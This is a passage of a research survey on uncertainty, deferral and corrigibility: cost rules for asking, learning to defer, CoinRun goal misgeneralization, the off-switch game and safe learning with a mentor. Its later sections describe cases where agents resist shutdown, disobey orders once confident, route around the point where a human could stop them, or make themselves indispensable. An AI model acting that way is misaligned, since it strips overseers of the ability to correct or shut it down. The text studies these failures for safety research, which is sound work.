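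The most direct test of epistemic uncertainty is Wizgall and colleagues' benchmark, which uses inputs from 13 real datasets and answers generated from known random functions with known noise. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and correct epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Two GP-based methods did best, while DEUP and an evidential network did worst. On the full wine test, the evidential network scored 0.48, slightly below chance, and DEUP scored 0.59. Methods did better when the true functions resembled their assumptions, but the best and worst methods were the same for all three families of functions. The benchmark tested DEUP on fixed datasets, whereas Lahlou and colleagues think it is most useful when new labels keep arriving.

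Every method in that benchmark tracked the spread of plausible functions more closely than it tracked the expected error of its own predictions. This supports Lahlou and colleagues' criticism that the usual measures miss bias, though their own remedy did badly. A builder who combines methods should therefore choose ones that miss different errors.

| Representation | What it needs | Errors it can miss |
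|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between hypotheses | A list or sample of plausible hypotheses that differ in relevant ways | Mistakes that all the hypotheses share |
| Joint predictions | Good forecasts of several answers together, from suitable assumptions or repeated answers | Mistakes shared by the people who gave the answers, and dependence that training never revealed |
| Distance from known cases | Features and a scale for which nearby cases have similar answers | Changes in features that the distance leaves out |
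| Conformal prediction sets | Labelled calibration cases exchangeable with those in use | Confident mistakes on new kinds of case, and poor coverage of a minority |
| Predicted error (DEUP) | Labelled cases outside the training data, and an estimate of the noise | Kinds of mistake absent from those cases |
| Evidential learning | A prior or penalty that sets how quickly certainty grows | False certainty produced by the training loss or a badly chosen penalty |
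| Credal sets | A suitable range of priors or models | Cases where the true probability lies outside the range |

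## Deciding whether to act, ask or defer

However a system represents its uncertainty, it should ask a question only if some possible answer would change what it does. Suppose a doctor thinks one of two bacteria, each equally likely, has infected a patient. A laboratory test would remove one bit of epistemic uncertainty. But if the same antibiotic kills both, the doctor will prescribe it whatever the test finds, so the test isn't worth even a small fee.

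### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to take an action that gains 10 if it is harmless and loses 1,000 if it is harmful. Doing nothing gains 0. Asking a person lowers the payoff by 2 but reveals whether the action is harmful, and the agent then acts only if it is harmless. The probability of harm is *p*.

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Act | 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 10 − 1,010*p* |
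| Do nothing | 0 |
| Ask | 10(1 − *p*) − 2 = 8 − 10*p* |

Asking is better than acting when 1,000*p* is more than 2, which means *p* is above 0.2%. It is better than doing nothing when 8 − 10*p* is positive, which means *p* is below 80%. The agent should therefore act when *p* is below 0.2%, ask when it is between 0.2% and 80%, and do nothing when it is above 80%, because the chance of gaining 10 is then too small to justify asking.

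The *value of information* is the average result with the answer minus the average result of the best choice without it, before subtracting the price of asking. Here it is

$$\min\{1000p,\; 10(1-p)\}$$

If the agent would otherwise act, the answer saves it 1,000*p* on average. If it would otherwise do nothing, the answer gains it 10(1 − *p*) on average. The answer's value peaks at about 9.9 when *p* is about 1%, where acting and doing nothing have the same expected value. At 50%, where entropy is highest, the value is only 5, so a system that ranked its questions by entropy would put them in the wrong order.

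The agent doesn't always need a precise *p*. If it knows only that *p* lies between 1% and 60%, it should ask. Precision matters much more near the lower limit. If the agent estimates *p* at 0.1% but the true value is 1%, it will act and get an average result of −0.1, whereas asking would have averaged 7.9. Checking estimates this small takes a lot of data, since 1,000 actions with a 0.2% chance of harm would include only about two harmful ones.

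People also make mistakes. If the supervisor approves 20% of harmful actions, asking brings 8 − 210*p* on average. The lower limit of the range in which asking is best rises only to 0.25%, but the upper limit falls from 80% to about 3.8%. An agent that thinks an action has a 50% chance of being harmful should then drop it without asking, because the supervisor might approve it even if it is harmful. If the supervisor also rejects 20% of harmless actions, asking is best only when the chance of harm is between about 0.5% and 2.9%.

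A KWIK learner ignores both *p*, the probability of harm, and the penalty for asking. It outputs ⊥ ("I don't know") whenever one plausible hypothesis predicts harm and another doesn't, even if the hypothesis predicting harm has a probability of only 0.01%. A rule that maximizes expected value would act in that case, because acting has an expected value of 9.9 and asking has 8.0. Over 10,000 separate decisions with *p* at 0.1%, that rule permits about ten harmful actions, because the total loss from them would be 10,000, while the loss from asking every time would be 20,000. That may be acceptable for scratched furniture, but not for irreversible harm.

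The calculation also covers only one decision. If one answer settles 100 identical decisions that the agent would otherwise make without seeing the results, the lower limit falls from 0.2% to 0.002%. Only a system that queries can count these later benefits.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for a classifier that can reject cases in 1970. Let every error cost 1 and every rejection cost *c*. Giving the most probable label costs, on average, 1 minus its probability, so the classifier should reject when

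$$\max_y p(y \mid x) \le 1 - c$$

With two labels, this means rejecting a case whenever either label's probability is between *c* and 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the classifier answers only if one label has a probability above 80%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets *c* vary from case to case, so a builder could set a higher *c* at night, when the expert would have to be woken.

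The agent in the example follows Chow's rule with a different loss for each kind of error. Compared with the right decision, acting wrongly loses 1,000 and wrongly doing nothing loses 10. Asking a question loses 2, so the two limits are 2/1,000 = 0.2% and 1 − 2/10 = 80%. If acting wrongly also lost only 10, the limits would be 20% and 80%, as in Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2.

The rule is optimal only if the classifier has the exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says is impossible in practice. The paper proposes a method that needs neither the probabilities nor the costs and instead caps how often the classifier may reject. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the classifier only needs to determine which side of the limit a probability is on. With *c* = 0.2, 88% and 96% lead to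 the same decision, so a builder can train the classifier to make that comparison directly.

The fixed penalty *c* for rejecting a case doesn't account for how well the human will do on it. Rejecting a coin toss, for example, helps only if the human can see how the coin landed.

### Learning where the human does better

Suppose a hospital receives equal numbers of two kinds of difficult X-ray, and the radiologist's time is free.

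| Kind of X-ray | Classifier is right | Radiologist is right | Chow's rule, *c* = 0.2 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint fracture | 70% | 65% | Radiologist | Classifier |
| Unusual angle | 85% | 99% | Classifier | Radiologist |

Chow's rule assigns each kind of case to whichever of the classifier and the radiologist is less accurate on it. The combined accuracy is 75%, below both the classifier alone (77.5%) and the radiologist alone (82%). Swapping the two assignments raises it to 84.5%.

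*Learning to defer* trains a system to make this comparison. For each training case, the system is charged for its own error if it answers, or for the human's error plus a price *c* if it defers. If *m* is the human's answer and *y* the right one, the best policy is to defer when

$$\Pr(m = y \mid x) - c > \max_y p(y \mid x)$$

For a human who is always right, this becomes Chow's rule again.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras and colleagues, 2017) tested learning to defer with three types of decision-maker and compared it with rejection learning, which ignores how good the human is at each case. At each rate of deferral, the system that had learned to defer was more accurate, and the best such systems beat both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier working alone. They also balanced accuracy and fairness better.

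These systems are hard to train with gradient methods because the number of errors changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, recast the problem as choosing among options with different penalties, one of which is to defer. They then derived a smooth loss that extends cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They proved that this loss is *consistent*, meaning roughly that a model that minimises it with unlimited data also minimises the error of the human and machine together.

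The training data must include both the human's answer to each case and the right answer. In many datasets the human's answer is the only label, so the builder needs a better source for the right answer, such as a biopsy. The human answers must also resemble those of the people who will handle the deferred cases. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a method for data in which some experts' answers are missing, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers experts who vary.

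None of this helps in the tank example. The brightness classifier and the analyst are both always right on the training pictures, so if deferring to the analyst carries any penalty, the system learns never to defer.

### Asking after the mistake

An agent may have no access to a supervisor until after training, in which case it has no data on when help is useful. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested ways for an agent to ask for help in this situation. Their agent played CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test, where the agent would jump over it and carry on to the right. The goals "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand wall" fitted every training level equally well, and the agent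 had learned the second, an error researchers call *goal misgeneralization*.

A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as the mentor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose the first agent's next move. The first agent did not learn from this help, so it was deferring rather than querying. Trinh and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods that asked equally often.

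Five methods had the agent ask for help when it seemed unsure what to do, for example when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. All five got the coin more often than the agent alone, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

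Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which learns what the training observations look like and flags new ones that differ too much. It barely beat the five methods based on the agent's uncertainty when using the screen image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when using the agent's internal features. Yet asking at random moments did about as well as this second version, and significantly better than the five uncertainty-based methods. Trinh and colleagues suspect that asking at random brings in the mentor early in the level, before the agent can miss the coin.

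To find out how much better asking could be, they also trained two systems on the test levels with the mentor available, which someone building a real system couldn't normally do. Both did far better than every other method and beat the mentor playing alone. The one that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the agent's internal features. It asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where a bad jump could carry the agent over a coin.

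This suggests that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all. Running right always earned the reward in training, so the agent could succeed without detecting the coin. If the features don't represent the coin, no threshold on them could detect when it is in the wrong place.

### Nineteen more environments

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the test from one game, CoinRun, to 19 environments (three grid mazes, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks). They compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. At each step, a policy gives control to either the novice or the expert, and it can take control back from the expert later. Each step under the expert incurs a penalty, set as a fraction of the average reward per step, and the final score combines results at several penalty levels. At the highest level, a novice that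 always hands over earns a reward of about zero.

The novice has mastered its training tasks and has no access to the expert during training, so the builder has to choose a threshold for asking without seeing the test tasks or the expert. To set the threshold, Danesh and colleagues train a weaker novice on a few tasks, use the real novice as the expert, and choose the value that works best for that pair. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

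No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Simple measures of the novice's confidence did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments.

Danesh and colleagues also tested what was limiting performance. Using perfect knowledge of test performance instead of the rehearsal made little difference in most environments, but replacing the threshold rules with neural networks trained on the test tasks helped substantially in ten. The main problem therefore seems to be that a threshold on a single score is too crude, wherever the builder sets it. In 15 environments, those networks also did better when they received observations of the environment as well as the novice's internal features and action probabilities, which agrees with the CoinRun result.

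All the experts in both studies were programs, and the penalty for asking a question never changed. The second study also left out environments for which the researchers couldn't build a realistic rehearsal. The comparison with random asking still shows that an agent that does better with help than without it may be benefiting only from the expert's help, not from its choice of when to ask.

### The off-switch game

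In these experiments the novice can't refuse to hand over control. A more capable agent might be able to refuse, and an agent with a fixed objective usually has a reason to, because it can't achieve the objective after someone switches it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* what would give an agent an incentive to leave its off switch working.

In their game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The robot wants to do what is best for the human but doesn't know *U*. The table gives the payoffs, which the two share.

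| Robot's choice | Human would switch it off | Human would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the human | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | *U* |

A rational human lets the robot act only if *U* is at least zero. Compared with its best alternative, the robot therefore gains the following by waiting:

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

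This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. It is the same as the value of information from the cost rule. If *U* is 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −1,000 with probability *p*, it equals min{10(1 − *p*), 1,000*p*}. The off-switch game differs only in assuming that asking loses no utility.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. It considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking is worth 10 on average. If it proposes the hotel first, the user approves with probability 60%, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 18. If the assistant is more confident that the hotel is a good choice, with a range of −10 to 90, booking is worth 40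 and deferring 40.5. If asking reduced the value by 1, it would still be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

The argument depends on the human's choice carrying information about *U*. If the off switch worked at random, the robot would learn nothing by waiting and would usually do better to avoid the switch. Human error has a similar but milder effect. If the confident hotel assistant mishears "yes" as "no", or "no" as "yes", more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book at once. The less confident assistant should keep deferring until it mishears about 31% of answers.

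Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition for a robot whose belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, π′ its slope, and *C* the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

The term with σ² is large when the robot is unsure and the human's choices depend closely on *U*. The other term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. Their example of a robot that shouldn't defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) extend the analysis to any belief and any pattern of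 human error, and find that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

A builder can't make the robot safe just by making it more uncertain. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

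An agent isn't certain to defer even when the question is free and the human is perfect. The result favouring deference resembles I. J. Good's (1967) theorem that free information never makes an agent's expected result worse. Good assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by conditional probability. Neth doubts that AI systems will meet these conditions. Exact updating is computationally intractable, and it is sometimes rational for an agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly to refuse free information. The same is true of some agents that give extra weight to the worst case, and some that use ranges of probability, such as the credal sets in the previous section.

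### When the agent stops deferring

An agent that defers only because it is unsure will stop deferring once it becomes confident. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of fully updated deference. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models how it happens. In each round, a human who sometimes makes mistakes orders a robot to take an action. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants, and obeys only if the order is best according to that estimate. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that really are best. By then it serves the human better than a robot that always obeys.

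That is a good outcome if the robot can represent what the human cares about. Milli and colleagues give an example in which it can't. Three actions have the features [−1, −1], [0, 0] and [1, 1], and the robot assumes the human values each action by a weighted sum of its two features. No choice of weights makes the middle action the single best one, so the robot will never follow an order to take it. The human may have good reasons that depend on a third feature, but the robot can only treat the order as a mistake. In simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too much, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed.

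*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can have the same effect. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) covers games in which a human and an AI share a goal that only the human knows. In Carey's game, a risky action gives a reward of 2 or −50 with equal odds, and a safe one gives 1. The human knows which reward applies. But 10% of robots have a sign error that makes them calculate 54 when the true reward is −50. They then take the risky action whatever the human orders, even if told to shut down, because shutting down looks worse than gaining 54. This happens in 5% of games and contributes −2.5 to the average reward. The other games can contribute at most 1.45, so no human strategy makes the robot worth using.

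If the builder hard-codes obedience to the shutdown order, the human can always order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where the human could stop it, it will take that route, and the average falls below zero again. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what they would have earned by continuing removes the reason to resist, but robots have a reason again if they gain even slightly from avoiding the button.

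### What the defenders reply

In a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post he wrote with Rachel Freedman, Adam Gleave replies that a confident agent is a problem only if it is wrong. If it has learned correctly what people want, they may lose little when it stops asking. But he agrees that Carey's objection then applies again. An agent convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream may treat a request for chocolate as a mistake.

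An agent that only watches people may also never become certain of their goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers human actions that are best under two different goals. If the action is the only best one under each goal, seeing it doesn't change the odds between them. If it is the only best one under the first goal but tied with one other action under the second, seeing it moves even odds only to two to one in favor of the first. An assistant still has a reason to ask if it considers both goals possible, but not if it never considered the second.

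Milli and colleagues suggest giving the robot more features than it probably needs. In their simulations, irrelevant features made it obey more often at first but didn't stop it from eventually doing as well as possible. They also propose that the robot obey every order during a trial period of, say, ten orders. It then counts how many of these orders, each taken alone, could be the best choice under its model. Unless nearly all of them could be, it concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying. This improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them when none were.

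Carey replies with the example of a robot that mistakes a good action and a bad one for the same action. It sees the human choose "the action" every time, so it predicts perfectly and passes the trial, then performs the bad action forever. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong, and that the robot has no incentive to remove. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

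More recent proposals try to build in deference directly instead of deriving it from the agent's doubt. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result assumes the agent is already trying to do what the human wants, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate objectives is enough for deference in a version of the off-switch game where the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses Paul Christiano's suggestion that training could reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown.

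An agent that obeys every order can still escape control. Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that it could make itself so indispensable that an alert human would have no good reason to switch it off. Control also depends on the human using the opportunity to intervene. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses whether to act or ask while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human checks the action only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee.

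Freedman and Gleave tested how much the original result depends on its assumptions. In a game of 100 rounds, a robot that proposes a harmful action and is told to shut down does better by staying on, because it can propose something else in the next round. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", removes this reason to stay on. Long plans are harder for people to judge than single actions, so the robot has more reason to doubt a refusal. Asking about every small step would solve that, but a household robot would then need permission to pick up each mug.

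Gleave would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, provided that its uncertainty is calibrated. This is the cost rule, and it has the same difficulty with small probabilities of harm. Gleave also notes, encouragingly, that when the robots in these examples failed to defer, they typically paused, gathered more information or did something cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the action the human had just rejected.

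## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

The cost rule in the previous section can permit about ten harmful actions in 10,000 decisions, which is too many if even one could be a catastrophe that cannot be undone. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of getting through all of them, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. To have a 99% chance, it would have to cut the risk at each step to about 0.001%.

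Most theory of learning by trial and error sets a weaker standard. It requires only that the average *regret* per step, meaning the shortfall in reward compared with a good reference policy, approach zero as the run gets longer. An agent can meet this standard and still be almost certain to fail. Suppose its risk of a fatal mistake at each step of a *T*-step run is 1/√*T*. In a 100-step run, the risk is 10% per step, and the agent survives about one run in 38,000. In a 10,000-step run, the risk falls to 1% per step, but the chance of surviving the whole run is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

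Trying things out is also dangerous in itself. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as it chooses action *a*. If it ever chooses *b*, it can never earn a reward again. A second environment is the same but with *a* and *b* swapped. Before its first move, the agent cannot tell which environment it is in, so no algorithm can do well in both.

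Kosoy calls the state with no reward a trap. Researchers usually assume that there are no traps, or that the agent starts over after each episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms with the usual guarantees for general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. But if a person knows which action is safe, the agent can find out by asking once.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

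*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that can ask a person, the *mentor*, for help. At each step *t*, the agent sees an input *x*ₜ and either takes an action *y*ₜ or queries the mentor. The mentor has a fixed policy π^m, which need not be optimal. After a query, the agent learns the mentor's action for that input and takes it.

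Each action has a payoff μₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is therefore the agent's chance of surviving the whole run, and the steps don't have to be independent. Regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and the agent's:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

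Plaut and colleagues want both the expected value of this total and the share of steps with a query to approach zero as *T* grows. The agent can't undo earlier risks. It knows *T* in advance and must take less risk at each step when the run is longer.

The agent never observes a payoff. In practice, people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so an agent that survived a 30% risk looks the same as one that took no risk. The agent learns only from the mentor's actions, so it can't discover that the mentor is careless. If the mentor takes a 0.1% risk at each step, the mentor's chance of survival approaches zero as the run gets longer, and an agent that is certain to cause a catastrophe then has almost no regret relative to the mentor. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

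### When an answer carries over to a similar case

To skip any question at all, the agent has to apply the mentor's answer for one input to another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that there is a number *L* such that, for all inputs *x* and *x*′,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The first payoff is for taking the mentor's action for *x*, and the second is for taking the mentor's action for *x*′ when the input is *x*. Using the action for *x*′ therefore changes the chance of survival by at most *L* times the distance between the two inputs.

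The safe action can reverse without breaking this assumption, as long as the danger grows gradually. Suppose a doctor leaves spots on an X-ray alone if they measure up to 3 mm and orders a biopsy for larger ones, and an unnecessary biopsy does no lasting harm. If the risk of leaving a spot alone rises by one percentage point for every 0.1 mm above 3 mm, an *L* of 0.1 per millimetre is enough. But if the risk jumps to 20% as soon as a spot passes 3 mm, the assumption fails because no *L* is large enough for every pair of spots. Comparing a 3 mm spot with a 3.1 mm one requires an *L* of at least 2 per millimetre, and comparing it with a 3.01 mm one requires at least 20.

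Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) say in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that if the risk jumped between a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot, a better encoding would treat the two as dissimilar. For example, a feature that is 0 up to 3 mm and 1 above it puts the two spots at least 1 apart, and an *L* of 0.2 is then enough. The agent only needs to measure how far a new case is from the nearest relevant earlier one, and doesn't need to know *L* or the encoding.

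That requirement is still demanding, because anyone who knew to add the 3 mm feature would already know where the danger starts. As with the tank pictures, the distance measure has to separate cases that need different actions, so local generalization depends on someone having already resolved the ambiguity in the training data.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary, though. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that it can't do this with few queries, even under the favourable conditions that their algorithm requires.

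### Why rare questions are not enough in general

Local generalization alone is not enough either. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm whose rate of queries approaches zero, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1, so on some problems the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. This holds even if the algorithm knows *L* and every input in advance.

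The proof constructs such a problem. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into *f* equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is completely safe. The other action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and dips to 1 − *L*/(2*f*) in the middle. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives no information about the other sections.

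The number of sections must be far larger than the number of queries, so that the agent has to guess in most sections, but far smaller than the number of steps, because the dips get shallower as the sections get narrower. With *Q* queries and *T* steps, √(*QT*) sections meet both requirements.

With a million steps, 100 queries and an *L* of 1, there are 10,000 sections. The agent has to guess in at least 9,900 of them and guesses wrong in about half, so it takes the wrong action about 495,000 times. Each wrong action lowers its chance of survival by only 0.0025% on average, but together they reduce it to about four in a million. With a million sections instead, an agent that was wrong at every step would still have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

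The mentor in this construction has 10,000 unrelated answers to teach. Most human expertise is presumably more structured, and the positive result depends on how structured it is.

### Following a likely policy and checking for precedent

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm achieves both aims if the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and one of two further conditions holds. Either the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on a good learner, or it has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are *smooth*. Inputs are smooth if the probability that they fall in any region is at most 1/σ times what it would be under a uniform distribution. Cut-offs on a continuous scale need the second condition, because an adversary that chooses exact inputs can force mistakes indefinitely by picking numbers between those already known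 to lie on either side of the cut-off.

For two possible actions and inputs with *n* features, the algorithm works as follows. The builder chooses a small number ε.

1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give each policy the same weight.
2. At each step, query the mentor with probability 1/√(ε*T*), whatever the input. After such a query, reduce the weight of the policies that would have acted differently.
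3. If there was no query, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Look through the stored cases in which the mentor took that same action. If none of them is within a distance of ε^(1/*n*) of the new input, query the mentor, take the mentor's action and store the case.
5. If one of them is close enough, take the proposed action.

The weighting in the first three steps is a version of Hedge, a standard method for combining predictors. It limits how often the agent acts differently from the mentor, and step 4 limits the harm from each such error. By local generalization, an action that the mentor took in a case as close as step 4 requires can lower the chance of survival by at most *L*ε^(1/*n*).

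Step 4 can lead the agent to ask for help with familiar inputs as well as unfamiliar ones. Suppose the proposed action for a 3.05 mm spot is to leave it alone, and the closest in size that the doctor left alone measured 2 mm. The agent may then ask, even though it has stored a 3.06 mm spot for which the doctor ordered a biopsy. A detector that used only the size of the spot would classify the case as familiar.

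With the best choice of ε, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on total regret shrinks in proportion to *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), and the bound on the query rate shrinks in proportion to *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2). If the inputs have one feature, the run must be eight times as long to halve the regret bound and 64 times as long to halve the query bound. With ten features, it must be about two million and four trillion times as long, respectively. An agent might do much better in practice, but these worst-case guarantees offer little reassurance about inputs as complicated as photographs.

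### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe, and it is compared with the mentor on the same inputs. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the method to agents that also earn rewards and whose actions determine which states they meet next. There may be traps, which are states from which the agent can never return, and nobody resets it. Regret now compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same start. If the agent's first step leads into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, the agent's regret includes all the reward the mentor would have gone on to earn.

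The proof builds the new guarantee from simpler ones. It starts with any algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions well when it is given the right answer after every step. The proof then changes the algorithm so that it receives the answer only at randomly chosen steps, and adds the check for a nearby precedent. The resulting algorithm avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor.

The last step is to show that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Avoiding catastrophe alone does not ensure this, because an agent could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. But the agent never observes payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent how likely actions are to lead to particular states. An agent that does well on all these payoffs must visit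 much the same states as the mentor, so it earns nearly as much reward.

Total regret and the number of queries both grow at most in proportion to *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), again ignoring logarithms, so the average of each approaches zero as *T* grows. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. For ten features, halving the bound on the rate of queries now requires a run about four million times as long, rather than four trillion times.

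They describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when there are many features, and suggest that recorded decisions could spare the agent from covering the whole space with queries. They also concede that measuring distances perfectly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. Even with one, the agent would only learn to imitate its mentor, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will ever do better.

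### Putting the caution in the prior

Bayesian methods start with a prior over hypotheses about the environment, the mentor or both, and don't need a measure of distance. They guard against the trouble that plausible hypotheses predict. The prior has to give the true hypothesis some weight, as in Taylor's grain-of-truth assumption. Plaut and colleagues avoided this approach because the calculations are usually intractable in complex environments. But their own method also relies on realizability, since the mentor's policy has to be in the class that the agent knows.

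| Method | What the prior must include | How often it asks | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | The true environment, the mentor's policy, and a version of the environment in which the feared event ends all reward | With a probability that approaches zero, at no stated rate | At least the mentor's performance in the limit, and probably no new kind of event caused by the agent |
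| Cautious imitator | The mentor's policy | With a probability that approaches zero | A limit on the probability of events that the mentor would be very unlikely to cause |
| Delegative agent | The true environment and mentor, as one pair on a finite list | In proportion to the fourth root of the planning horizon, at most | Average reward that approaches the best possible |
| Harm bound | The true theory of the world | Never, since it rejects risky actions | An estimate that is at least the true probability of harm, given enough data |

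*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that can query a mentor. The agent collects models of the world, most probable first, until they cover a share β of the posterior. It then follows the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. To decide whether to query the mentor, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from the posterior. It queries if the drawn mentor's expected reward in the drawn world exceeds the agent's own worst-case expected reward by more than a random margin. It also queries if every policy has a worst-case expected reward of zero.

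The safety argument makes deliberate use of ambiguity. Let *E* be something that has never happened, such as the release of a certain toxin. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a copy in which all reward stops for ever once *E* happens. Until then both make the same predictions, so no data can change their relative weights. As long as μ_E is among the models the agent considers, any plan that brings about *E* has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or queries the mentor. If *w*(μ_E) is the prior weight of the altered copy, the probability that the agent ever causes *E* for the first time is at most

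$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

For a weight of one in a million, keeping this below 1% requires a β above 0.99999999. Nobody has to define *E* or even think of it, because the prior can include every model up to some level of complexity. But the argument applies equally to new events that would be welcome, and it no longer applies to *E* once the mentor has caused it. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and it can do better. If heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives ½ and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. They present the agent as an ideal because it is tractable only with very simple models.

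In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) give an agent a prior over possible mentors. The agent doesn't need a model of the world because it only imitates. At each step it selects the leading models of the mentor, which are those whose posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models ranked at or above them. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. When the leading models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent queries the mentor.

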